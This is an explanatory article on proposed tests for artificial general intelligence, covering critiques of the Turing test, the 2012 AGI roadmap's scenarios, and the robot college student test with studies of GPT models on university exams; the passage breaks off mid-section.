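# Tests for artificial general intelligence beyond the Turing test: university enrolment, household and paid work, and unfamiliar video games

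## What a test of general intelligence has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can, including tasks that are new to it. Researchers disagree about when a machine would qualify, so some have proposed tests made up of concrete tasks, chosen so that success would settle or nearly settle the question. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, now called the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its typed conversation from a human's.

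Since the 2000s, several people have suggested more practical replacements for the Turing test. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, wanted a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and others turned his doubt into a test. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed testing whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. A fourth proposal is to have a machine learn video games it has never seen.

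### Narrow and general systems

All these tests are meant to separate general systems from narrow ones. A narrow system does well in one domain but cannot carry its skill to another unless people rebuild or retrain it. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop, gives two IBM examples. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, answering questions that could be about anything, but engineers would have had to reprogram much of it for insurance or call-centre work, and people would have had to score relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person whenever a new sort of task comes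 up.

Watson shows that the number of topics a system covers is a poor guide to its generality. A better guide is whether the system can adapt to a new task itself or needs its engineers to adapt it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) therefore defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. It adopts the AI researcher François Chollet's idea that how efficiently a system learns new skills matters more than which skills it already has.

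A system with a large stock of skills can look generally intelligent. Luke Muehlhauser made this point in *What is AGI?*, written in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by imagining a "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs into one system. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. He noted that individual people are also good at a few things and mediocre or bad at most. But the bundle would lack the ability to take on a more or less arbitrary new problem, or to use in one domain what it had learned in another. A test made up only of tasks the bundle already covers would not reveal that it lacks this ability.

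Generality also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, recounts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 criticism of a well-known scheme that classifies systems only as "narrow" or "general". They proposed five levels instead, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. A system might well be more general than Watson but less general than a person, and a test with a single pass mark can't show that.

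### The Turing test and two complaints about it

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a computer, and must decide which is which. If the computer misleads interrogators often enough, Turing proposed, it can think. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he didn't specify how long a game should last or how many games to play, and scholars still argue over the scoring. Some take their pass mark from the paper's forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

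Researchers looked for alternatives to the Turing test mainly because of two complaints, and Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) make both in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*. One is that a program can do well by faking. They observe that winners of chatbot contests tend to rely on "clever hard-coded conversational gambits". The program that won the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, did so partly by imitating human typing errors. Eugene Goostman, a later chatbot, posed as a boy of 13 living in Odesa whose first language wasn't English, so that judges would forgive its mistakes. In one competition, a third of the judges took it for a human.

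Language models converse far better than those programs did, but the same complaint applies to them. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then pick the human. When prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, far more often than the real people. Without the persona, its share fell to 36%. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, so the difference between a clear pass and a clear failure came from a character description written by people. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's May 2026 account of the study, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and explains that the models did well because they made mistakes like a human would.

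A pass is also ambiguous because it depends on the judge. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two ways in which a machine's text can go undetected. The text may match what people write so closely that no judge could do better than guess, or it may contain clues that the judge misses. The researchers gave people and language models pairs of short answers to questions about stories, one by a human and one by a model, and measured how well each judge told them apart on a scale where 0 means guesswork. For answers by GPT-5, people scored 0.77 at picking out the machine's answer and only 0.27 at picking out the person's. GPT-5 as judge scored about 2 on both. A simple statistical model using features such as typos, punctuation and redundancy sorted the same answers with 92.5% accuracy. The study used single written answers, not conversations, so the figures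 do not carry over directly to Turing's game. Still, they give reason to doubt that fooling a human judge proves the machine's text matches human text.

The other complaint is that the test gives researchers no gradual measure of progress. Lehman and Miikkulainen say the test may in effect be binary, because a program that lacks any of the complex components needed to imitate a person fails dramatically. A team gets no credit for building one component well. French (1990) had earlier made a philosophical version of this complaint in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, objecting that the test makes no allowance for the degrees of intelligence that plainly exist, from spiders through sparrows, dogs and monkeys to children and adults.

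Defenders of the Turing test reply that organisers can adjust its difficulty. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests varying the age or linguistic ability of the human player, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests letting judges state probabilities instead of giving a verdict. These changes would produce finer scores, but the scores in Jones and Bergen's experiment did not track progress towards general intelligence. ELIZA, a 1960s program that picks out keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions, was judged human 23% of the time, while GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, was judged human 21% of the time.

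Lehman and Miikkulainen also raise the practical objection that every game needs live human judges, so developers cannot run the thousands or millions of practice trials that much of machine learning depends on. They wanted an automatic replacement that would help research progress. It also had to be a test that only a powerful and general AI could pass at a human level, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

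### Necessity and sufficiency

People who propose a test for AGI may be making either of two claims. The claim of necessity is that any general intelligence could pass the test, which would mean that a machine that fails is not generally intelligent. The claim of sufficiency is that only a general intelligence could pass it, which would mean that a machine that passes is generally intelligent.

Suppose we want to test whether someone can cook. Boiling an egg is a necessary test because anyone who can cook can do it, but so can plenty of people who can make nothing else. Running a restaurant kitchen for a year is close to a sufficient test, because someone who can't cook wouldn't last. Most good home cooks wouldn't last either, so failing this test is only weak evidence that someone can't cook.

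Lists of AGI tests tend to blur the claim that any system that passes has general intelligence with the claim that any system with general intelligence would pass. Muehlhauser lists the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot college student test and the employment test as possible "operational definitions" of AGI, in what he took to be rising order of difficulty. A definition makes both claims. Turing claimed only that doing well in his imitation game was enough to count as thinking, and he accepted that a machine might think in a way very different from ours and do badly.

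French illustrated that gap with a parable. On a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls, two philosophers decide to certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can surely fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail even though they can fly too. French thought the Turing test had the same flaw because it would detect only intelligence "as practiced by a human being".

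The danger is hard to avoid because humans are the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study. *What General Intelligence Requires* describes this as a sample of one, from which researchers must separate what any general intelligence would need from what people happen to have. Hands are an obvious example of the latter. The scheme that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised counts physical abilities towards a system's generality but does not require them. On that view, a machine with no body could be generally intelligent even if it could not make coffee.

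The philosopher Ned Block challenged the idea that passing a behavioural test is sufficient to show intelligence. He imagined a creature controlled by a table with a stored response for every possible input at every stage of its life. It would behave exactly like a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he was right, no test of behaviour can be logically sufficient. Nobody could build the table, though. One calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts a table for just fifty conversational exchanges at about 10^22,278 entries, far too many to fit in the observable universe. But ruling out the table does not rule out every other way of simulating intelligence, according to the encyclopedia. In practice, then, whether a test is sufficient depends on which shortcuts engineers can find and have the resources to build.

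Machines have succeeded at hard tasks through shortcuts that leading scientists did not expect. In 1958 Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. Deep Blue later reached that strength largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Grandmaster chess is a poor test of general intelligence because a narrow machine can pass it and nearly all people, who are generally intelligent, would fail it.

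A wider task offers some protection against a machine passing with a single skill. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that conversation takes more than one skill, since a good interrogator can bring in arithmetic, politics or the rules of a game. That answer is fair for long tests with expert interrogators, but much weaker for five minutes of small talk.

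Few tests will be perfectly necessary or sufficient, so it helps to treat the result as evidence. If 90% of general systems and 30% of the narrow systems entered for a test would pass it, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by three (0.9 divided by 0.3), and a failure divides them by seven (0.7 divided by 0.1). The test is closer to necessary the nearer the first percentage is to 100, and closer to sufficient the nearer the second is to zero. The second percentage is likely to rise once a test becomes famous, because people start building narrow systems to pass it.

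*Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls performance benchmarks "probably necessary but insufficient evidence" for any claim that AGI has arrived. Adams and colleagues thought their own lists of competencies and criteria were most likely neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Five questions to ask of any test

The same roadmap requires researchers to specify the machine, its tasks and its environment well. Otherwise, even a convincing demonstration may be very hard for others to repeat or compare with other results. The roadmap also calls for a performance metric for each task. These requirements and the problem of shortcuts can be summarized as five questions, listed below with answers for the Turing test as Jones and Bergen ran it.

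| Question | Answer for the Turing test |
|---|---|
| What does the machine get? | A written prompt, with or without a persona, and the interrogator's typed messages |
| What must it do? | Hold a text conversation while a human player does the same |
| What do the testers measure? | How often interrogators pick the machine as the human |
| What counts as a pass? | Interrogators pick the machine at least as often as they pick the real person |
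| What could produce a pass without general ability? | A persona supplied by people, well-placed mistakes, or interrogators who miss the clues |

The designers of a test can answer the first four questions by writing rules. The answer to the last depends on what builders come up with afterwards. If builders know the tasks in advance, for instance, they can write a specialised routine for each one and a "big switch statement" to choose between them. Other shortcuts are harder to foresee. Muehlhauser said that in the 1960s he might well have taken a car that could drive itself through traffic as a sign that AGI had arrived. But Google built its driverless car using what he called "cheats", such as first mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country in high precision.

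## The 2012 roadmap and the tests it proposed

In October 2009 a group of AI researchers met at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to look for ways to judge progress towards AGI. Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel, an engineering professor there, organised the meeting. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist who took part, wrote it up within days in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. He wrote that the main difficulty was that nobody really knew how intelligence works, or even whether it rests on a few powerful principles or on "a huge kludge of random techniques". So the group began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do and that no hand-coded narrow program could.

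Sam Adams of IBM and eleven co-authors, including Goertzel, Arel and Hall, published the roadmap, the best-known catalogue of AGI tests, in 2012. They thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a fine-grained measure of it, so they settled for Nilsson's practical goal of a general-purpose system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. Before describing any tests, they asked what conditions a test should impose, what a machine would need to cope with them, and which human abilities the tasks should draw on.

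### Conditions for the test and requirements for the machine

The conditions came from *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010), which listed eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. The table gives the roadmap's version, with an example of what each condition would exclude.

| Characteristic | Example of what it excludes |
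|---|---|
| C1. The environment is complex, and its objects are varied, structured and interacting | A world of identical blocks |
| C2. The environment is dynamic and open | A board that changes only when a player moves |
| C3. Patterns that matter to the task occur on several time scales | A game in which only the next second counts |
| C4. Other agents affect how well the machine does | A puzzle that the machine solves alone |
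| C5. Tasks can be complex, diverse and novel | One task repeated many times |
| C6. The machine's interactions with its surroundings are complex but limited | A program that reads the whole state of the world directly |
| C7. The machine has limited computing power | Trying every possible action |
| C8. The machine exists continually over a long time | Wiping its memory after each task |

Adams and colleagues tightened the list in two places. They wanted objects to have internal structure (C1), so that a simple label for each wouldn't be enough, and the environment to be open (C2), so that a machine couldn't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Chess fails C2 because its pieces come from a fixed set, and C8 because a chess program can treat every game as its first.

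Laird and Wray used these characteristics to derive twelve requirements for the machine itself, numbered R0 to R11. R0 matters most for generality. Laird and Wray required a fixed structure for all tasks, but Adams and colleagues changed this to require that the machine take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. Under the revised rule, which Watson fails, a system may grow and even alter its own structure dramatically, as long as it makes the changes itself.

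R1 requires a symbol system, meaning that the machine can combine internal tokens that stand for things. R2 to R8 concern knowledge. The machine must be able to use knowledge tied to a particular sense, such as what a thing looks like, and large, varied stores of both specific and general facts. It must hold beliefs about things it can't currently perceive, know how to break an activity into steps and sub-steps, and know something about its own thinking. R9 requires it to deliberate briefly or at length as the situation allows. R10 and R11 require it to learn in many ways, and to do so bit by bit while it is working.

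A current language model does much better on R0 than Watson did, because a user can give it a new task in a sentence. R11 is harder for it to meet, because developers usually freeze a model's weights after training, so what it learns while working lasts only in its current context or in notes that it saves.

### Fourteen areas of competence

Adams and colleagues next listed human abilities, because they thought that without a list researchers would too easily pick an environment and then set only the tasks that happened to suit it. The list has fourteen areas: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (moving about and using tools), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and quantitative skills. Each has several subareas; perception includes smell and taste, for example, and motivation includes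 altruism and putting off a reward. They offered the list as an intuitive aid to inventing tasks, because cognitive science couldn't supply a complete one.

The roadmap deliberately leaves the competencies unordered, because any official order would have favoured one camp of researchers. Those in developmental robotics often want a machine to see and move before it talks, while those who favour logic tend to start with language and inference. The roadmap does place the tests on a chart of human development. One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, from the infant's seeing and grasping to the adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from the people around them and from cultural tools such as books and calculators.

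### Seven scenarios under six headings

Adams and colleagues called their tests scenarios. A scenario combines a set of tasks with the environment in which the machine does them and the way it interacts with that environment. They included all three because a task means little without its setting. For example, much of the technology in a car that can drive itself across a desert would be useful in a city, but its designers would have to rethink the tasks.

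Adams and colleagues promise seven scenarios, but their article has only six headings: general video-game learning, preschool learning, reading comprehension, story or scene comprehension, school learning and the Wozniak test. They don't explain the difference. The total would be seven if robot and virtual preschools were counted separately, as they are in the table of example tasks, or if stories and scenes were.

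In the video-game scenario, a machine learns games its developers have never seen; in the school scenario, a virtual student joins a high-school class; and in the Wozniak test, a robot makes coffee in a stranger's home. The other three scenarios are based on what young children do.

In the **preschool learning** test, a robot or a simulated character in a virtual world attends something like a nursery school. Turing suggested in 1950 that researchers might simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's. The room would have a table of blocks, a circle of chairs where people sit and talk with the machine, objects to handle, and areas for kicking and throwing balls and for watching and acting out roles. The machine should show kinds of thinking similar to a child's, but it isn't expected to pass for one. Testers can borrow from the many tests psychologists have developed for young children.

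One borrowed task tests whether the machine understands that another person can be wrong. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, Ben asks him where the ball is, and the tester asks the machine where Sam thinks it is. The right answer is the red box. A machine that answers "the blue box" has failed to distinguish Sam's belief from its own. Psychologists have used puzzles like this for decades, so a language model's training text will include many of them. A right answer to the familiar version is therefore weaker evidence than a right answer to one with an unexpected twist. Adams and colleagues had variants in mind.

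In another task, a machine learns to build something from blocks, such as a pyramid. It should learn faster when a teacher adds spoken instruction to imitation and reward. In a memory task, a robot answers questions about its past. It should remember events that brought it an unusually large or small reward significantly better than events at random times.

Both tasks show how easily a test modelled on children can end up testing whether a robot is childlike. A robot that could build the pyramid at first sight would fail because it would gain nothing from instruction, and a robot with a perfect record of its life would fail because it would remember dull afternoons as well as exciting ones. French's helicopter likewise fails a test of flight modelled on seagulls. A posture task avoids this problem. A teacher moves the robot's body into a position, and the robot must return to normal standing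 and then take up the position again. A robot with better-than-human control of its body would do this well.

The **reading comprehension** scenario needs no body. The machine works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the tests schools use to track children's progress. The first books are harder than they sound because much of the story is in the pictures. The machine has to match the characters in the text to the figures in the drawings and work out what they are doing from a single pose, whereas research on action recognition usually uses a sequence of video frames. Next come early chapter books, where most of the story is in the text and the pictures add to it.

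Adams and colleagues adopted four reader roles from a 2001 teachers' guide. A code breaker turns writing into speech and back. A meaning maker understands what the text states and implies. A text user recognises whether a book is fact or fiction and reads it accordingly. A text critic looks for misinformation and unfairness, considers why the author presented things in a particular way, and asks whether the book could be better. The critic's role was new to people working on language understanding in 2012, because it required reasoning about a text's quality and its author's intentions as well as its content.

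The scenario meets the eight characteristics only if some of them are read loosely. A book doesn't change while the machine reads it, so the machine only reasons about a dynamic world (C2) and never acts in one. Other people affect the result (C4) only if the curriculum includes group exercises. The tasks are fixed in advance and count as novel (C5) only because they are new to the machine. They may not be new to a model trained on much of the internet, which may already have read the books and the tests.

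In the **story or scene comprehension** test, a machine retells a story in another form. It might read a story and turn it into a film sequence, or watch a cartoon and describe in words what happened. The material can include theatre and other real-world scenes. Testers can give the same input to competing systems and to children, which makes comparison much easier than in a preschool. In a more interactive version, a machine would respond to a teacher, or two machines would learn to communicate with each other.

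The basic version ignores how a system acts on its surroundings and what it needs. Some researchers argue that only a motivated system that interacts with the world could become generally intelligent. Adams and colleagues thought the scenario would let people compare such systems with ones that merely process what they receive. But their table included no example tasks for this scenario or for the reading scenario, so both remained outlines.

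### The coverage rule and the authors' doubts

To turn a scenario into a test, researchers would have to write a set of scored tasks. Adams and colleagues required that the tasks for each scenario together cover all the competency areas.

Some of their own scenarios don't easily satisfy this rule. Actuation includes physical skills, tool use and navigation, and a test of reading books doesn't obviously involve any of these. The reading scenario can't produce a complete AGI test unless researchers add something for the machine to move. Adams and colleagues don't discuss this problem.

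They also suggested how to interpret partial results. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the competency areas, in several scenarios, its creators could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% that they were almost there. With fourteen areas, those thresholds are about four, seven and thirteen areas. This scale weights all areas equally, so a machine that did well in every area except learning would count as almost an AGI, even though it would be a narrow system.

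Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, later concluded that tests of full human-level AGI could be relatively straightforward, but that measures of partial progress were still controversial. His example of a test for full human-level AGI was a robot graduating from elementary school or university.

Laird and Wray had supposed that their requirements were necessary for human-level intelligence but not yet sufficient. Adams and colleagues began the roadmap with a similar view, describing the eight characteristics as "necessary (if not sufficient)" for weeding out most narrow approaches. By the end of the article, they doubted that the criteria were even necessary, and they saw no obvious way to derive a precise measure of progress from their scenarios and competencies.

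They also recognised that developers could handle a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a program with separate code for each task. They therefore preferred a few dozen closely related and fairly broad tasks, in a setting that developers couldn't prepare for in detail, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook instead of one the testers had named in advance.

Adams and colleagues said they were proposing a roadmap, not a contest. They expected a contest to attract researchers from some schools of thought and put off others, because its organizers would have to decide which tasks came first or mattered most. They also doubted that a successful contest could ever cover the whole map. They would have welcomed one, but they mainly wanted many groups to try different methods on the same scenarios and learn from each other.

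### How the catalogue became a short list

The popular list of AGI tests comes at least as much from Muehlhauser's 2013 article for MIRI as from the roadmap. Of his four tests, only the coffee test is one of the roadmap's scenarios. The employment test comes from Nilsson's 2005 article, which is also the source of the roadmap's goal. For the Turing test, Muehlhauser used the likely conditions for the top Loebner Prize, under which a program would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation and also interpret sound and pictures. He took the robot college student test from a 2012 piece by Goertzel.

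The connection between the college test and the roadmap is unclear. In *CogPrime*, an overview of his own AGI design, Goertzel (2012) credited the roadmap article with an online university test, a physical university test and an "artificial scientist" test, in which a machine writes and publishes original papers. Goertzel co-wrote the article, but the published version describes none of these tests, and its virtual student goes to high school. He may have been remembering discussions that were not published.

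The shortening also changed what the tests were for. The roadmap's scenarios were settings where researchers would use many tasks to measure many abilities, whereas a single achievement on Muehlhauser's list could be enough to show that a machine had general intelligence. The roadmap had already moved partway towards this by treating the coffee test as an equivalent of the Turing test for machines with bodies. Muehlhauser's list left out the preschool, reading, story and video game scenarios, along with the coverage rule.

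By 2024, Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* listed six tests: Muehlhauser's four, an "Ikea test" and a "Modern Turing Test". The Ikea test goes back to a January 2015 workshop in Austin, Texas, where about 50 researchers discussed how to replace Turing's test. One of the organisers recalled in Scientific American that they first looked for a single test but soon decided on several, because intelligence, like athletic ability, can't be measured by just one. Unlike the researchers behind the roadmap, they wanted a competition.

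Charlie Ortiz, an AI manager at the software company Nuance Communications, probably devised the Ikea test, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spoke for the workshop, probably made it known. Gizmodo's *8 Possible Alternatives to the Turing Test* credits Ortiz, who objected that Turing's test concentrates on verbal behaviour. Wikipedia's editors credit Marcus, who called it the Ikea test in Vice's *The Plan to Replace the Turing Test with a Turing Olympics*.

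The task also changed between accounts. In the BBC's *Is flat-pack furniture the ultimate test for robots?*, Marcus describes a machine that assembles furniture from a diagram and the necessary parts. According to Nautilus, the robot would work with a person, interpreting written instructions, choosing the right piece and holding it in position while the person turned the screw. In Wikipedia's version, the robot assembles the furniture alone, so the task doesn't test cooperation.

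Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the Modern Turing Test in *MIT Technology Review* in July 2023. An AI model receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million.

People are still adding to the list. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) argued that the traditional Turing test can't reliably detect AGI and proposed a "Turing-AGI Test". According to a post about it on the forum of his education company, *The Batch*, a judge may set any experience lasting several days, without revealing it in advance, which would make it hard to prepare a routine for each task. The post also expresses doubt that people can design a test novel enough to keep a machine from relying on familiar patterns.

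### Current models and the childhood scenarios

Because Adams and colleagues set no pass marks for preschool, reading or stories, a model can't strictly pass or fail any of them. Current models come closest to meeting the reading test. They can take in text and pictures together, and Wikipedia's editors noted in 2024 that language models could pass degree-level exams. Inferring from those harder exams, a 2026 model would be very unlikely to fail a written reading test for ten-year-olds. But passing the final test wouldn't show that a model could progress from picture books as a child does.

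The evidence is weaker for stories and scenes. Zhao and colleagues' experiment used answers about stories, but it tested how easily judges could detect the machine, not how well the machine understood what it read. AI systems can produce video from text and describe video in words, but the roadmap's test also requires the machine to keep the characters, events and motives intact when it moves a story from one form to the other.

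The preschool test has a virtual version and a robot version. A language model can attempt the spoken tasks in the virtual version, such as the red-ball question. The robot version requires a single machine to handle blocks, play with balls, control its posture and hold a conversation, and a language model's test scores can't show that any robot does this.

A 2025 definition of AGI also uses percentages, rating models with a battery of tests. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, compares the battery to the psychometric tests that people take and gives the scores as 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. The roadmap's percentages measure something different, the share of fourteen areas in which a system does well across several scenarios, so the higher score doesn't amount to a rise from "interesting" to "very substantial" progress on the roadmap's scale. The critique mainly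 objects that the definition uses human-centred theories of mind to decide what counts as intelligence. The roadmap is open to the same objection, because it takes its stages from Piaget and includes smell and taste among its competencies.

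## Enrolling a robot at a university

Ben Goertzel proposed the robot college student test in 2012. As MIRI quotes him, he would accept that someone had created an AGI once a robot could enrol at a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans" and get its degree. As worded, the test treats a degree only as sufficient evidence of AGI, so a robot that didn't finish its degree could still be generally intelligent, as many people without degrees are.

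Unlike a machine in Turing's game, a robot enrolled at a university doesn't have to pass as a person. Deliberate typing errors and a likeable persona can make a machine seem human, but they earn no marks on a mechanics paper. University staff write the tasks to teach and grade students, so neither the robot's builders nor their rivals choose them. The robot also receives dozens of marks rather than an interrogator's single verdict, although the share of courses it has passed doesn't necessarily indicate how close it is to general intelligence.

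### The roadmap's virtual pupil

The 2012 roadmap's school scenario is a similar but easier test, set in a high school. Adams and colleagues would put a software agent without a robot body in a real class. The agent operates in a simplified virtual copy of the classroom, which a big screen shows to everyone in the room. Simple avatars represent the teacher, the students and the agent. Recording equipment updates the copy to match the real room by analysing the scene, recognising speech and interpreting gestures. The agent receives the results as symbols. For example, it might receive a statement that the teacher is pointing at the board, while a robot would receive a video image. The agent also receives the textbook in symbolic form.

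The agent therefore doesn't need to see, hear, keep its balance or walk around the desks. Adams and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to study classroom learning without waiting for advances in the rest of robotics, and they allowed for adding the harder senses later.

Where the software isn't good enough, hidden human operators are allowed to do its work, including language comprehension, and the students aren't supposed to know about them. This concession is bigger than it looks, because understanding what a teacher means is a large part of learning from one. If an operator turns a rambling explanation into a few clean symbols, they have done some of the robot's thinking. Testers today could give most of this work to speech recognition and a language model, which would at least avoid relying on people for it.

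In their roadmap, Adams and colleagues propose assessing the agent on more than a university would. They would assess how it solves a problem as well as whether it succeeds, using measures that education researchers developed for self-regulated learning (roughly, how students plan and check their own studying). They would score its social performance using surveys of its classmates and standard psychological measures. They also suggest measuring how the agent's presence affects other students' learning. Universities rarely grade any of this, so a robot could pass Goertzel's test even if it made studying harder for its classmates.

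The roadmap's sample task for this scenario starts the agent with a few basic concepts, such as a number, a variable and a function. The agent must then learn to solve a textbook's problems using techniques described in the same book, moving from simple problems to advanced ones and from one domain to another. Goertzel's sentence sets no starting point, which is the biggest weakness of his test when it is applied to a modern language model.

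### The parts of a degree

A degree bundles several quite different tests, and each has its own way round.

| Part | Ability it should draw on | How a machine could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | School-level competence in several subjects | The university waives its entry requirements |
| Lectures | Following long explanations in speech, slides and diagrams | Someone supplies transcripts, or the machine skips the lectures |
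| Laboratories | Handling unfamiliar equipment and noticing when a measurement has gone wrong | Its developers pick a degree without laboratories |
| Group work | Dividing up a job, keeping to agreements and settling disputes | Its classmates do the coordinating |
| Coursework | Planning over days or weeks and finding sources | A person breaks each assignment into small steps |
| Examinations | Applying knowledge alone and against the clock | The questions resemble ones in its training data |
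| Final project and viva (an oral examination) | Open-ended work, and defending it against any question | Someone feeds it answers during a remote viva |
| Several years of study | Remembering earlier courses and building on them | It knew the whole syllabus before it arrived |

Goertzel didn't say which degree the robot should take. A mathematics degree involves little or no laboratory work, whereas a nursing degree requires looking after patients. If the developers can choose, they'll pick whatever suits their machine, and they can spend years preparing for it. A better rule would let the testers pick the subject and university after the machine is finished.

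He used the word "robot", and taking classes as humans do suggests attending lectures in person. A 2019 list on the Virtual Humans blog separates the online student test, in which a machine takes an online course as though it were an ordinary student, from the robot college student test, which comes later in the list. An online test is fairer to a machine that thinks well but has no body. However, it leaves out laboratory work, most group work and finding the way around campus, so passing it is weaker evidence of general intelligence.

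Deciding how much help to allow is harder, because human students get a lot of it from tutors, calculators, study groups and friends. A robot would also have engineers. They should be free to repair a broken wrist, but if they retrain the model on past papers every summer, they are doing part of the learning. The roadmap's rule against reprogramming a machine for new tasks would also forbid this. One workable rule is that after enrolment anyone may teach the robot, but nobody may change its program or retrain it.

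### Forty passes in a row

Suppose a degree consists of 40 courses, and a machine has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing them all is 0.95^40, or about 13%. To have an even chance of graduating, it would need about a 98.3% chance of passing each course.

If the university allows one resit per course, the machine fails a course only if it fails twice, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Its chance of passing all 40 courses is then 0.9975^40, or about 90%. The resit rule alone changes the same machine from a probable dropout to a probable graduate, so a claim that a machine could earn a degree means little without the resit rules.

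The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because a machine's failures tend to have a common cause. A machine that is certain to pass 38 of the courses and fail the other two, which need hands, still has an average pass rate of 95%, but it can't graduate, even with resits. A candidate can usually pass a single exam while leaving their worst questions blank, and the final mark doesn't show the gap. A degree is a better test in this respect because a student can't skip a compulsory laboratory course.

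A degree also covers more kinds of work over a much longer period than an exam, which tests one subject in an afternoon. A student has to turn in essays, code and measurements for several years, and still know enough first-year calculus to follow third-year quantum mechanics.

### From single exams to whole courses

The best-known attempt at the admission stage is the Todai Robot Project, led by Noriko Arai at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. It aimed to build an AI that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exams. By 2016 the system was scoring higher than most human candidates on a national mock exam but still fell short of the university's standard. Passing would have met only one part of Goertzel's test, because the project covered just admission.

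After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, lecturers tried it on their own exams. For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) copied its answers by hand onto an exam sheet, which graders marked blind alongside those of 200 students in Tübingen. ChatGPT narrowly passed, with 20.5 points out of 40. They found that the newer GPT-4 would have earned about 17% more points, matching the average student.

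Early results on whole courses were worse. According to *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), ChatGPT earned 60.6% and a D in one engineering course, while its exam scores in others ranged from 23% to 57%. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023) put ChatGPT's overall grade at 1.5, enough for course credit but below the average a student needs to graduate.

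Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, using 5,579 questions from real exams, assignments and exercises in 50 courses at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. They put each question to GPT-4 in eight ways and took its most common answer, which was right 65.8% of the time on average. They grouped the courses into nine programmes and counted how many courses in each GPT-4 would pass at different pass marks. The table shows the results for four of the programmes.

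| Programme | Courses passed at 50% | At 60% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering (first year) | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Physics bachelor's | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Computer science bachelor's | 92% | 67% | 50% |
| Computer science master's | 100% | 83% | 50% |

Averages like these overstate how well a candidate would do in a degree, which requires passing every course. GPT-4 passed every sampled course in only three of the nine programmes at a pass mark of 50%, and in none at 60%. Borges and colleagues tested a very broad set of written questions, but much less than a degree requires, because the sample covered a third to two thirds of each programme's required courses and left out projects. GPT-4 also marked the open-ended answers itself, and on a sample that human graders marked too, its marks were about 2.75% higher than theirs.

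Pimbblet and Morrell (2024), in *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, came closer to actual enrolment by testing GPT-4 on every assessment in the University of Hull's three-year physics degree. Under their method, which they called "maximal intelligent cheating", they could reword questions, split them into parts, coach the model and describe diagrams in words, but they submitted only what the model wrote. They marked the work themselves using the published marking schemes.

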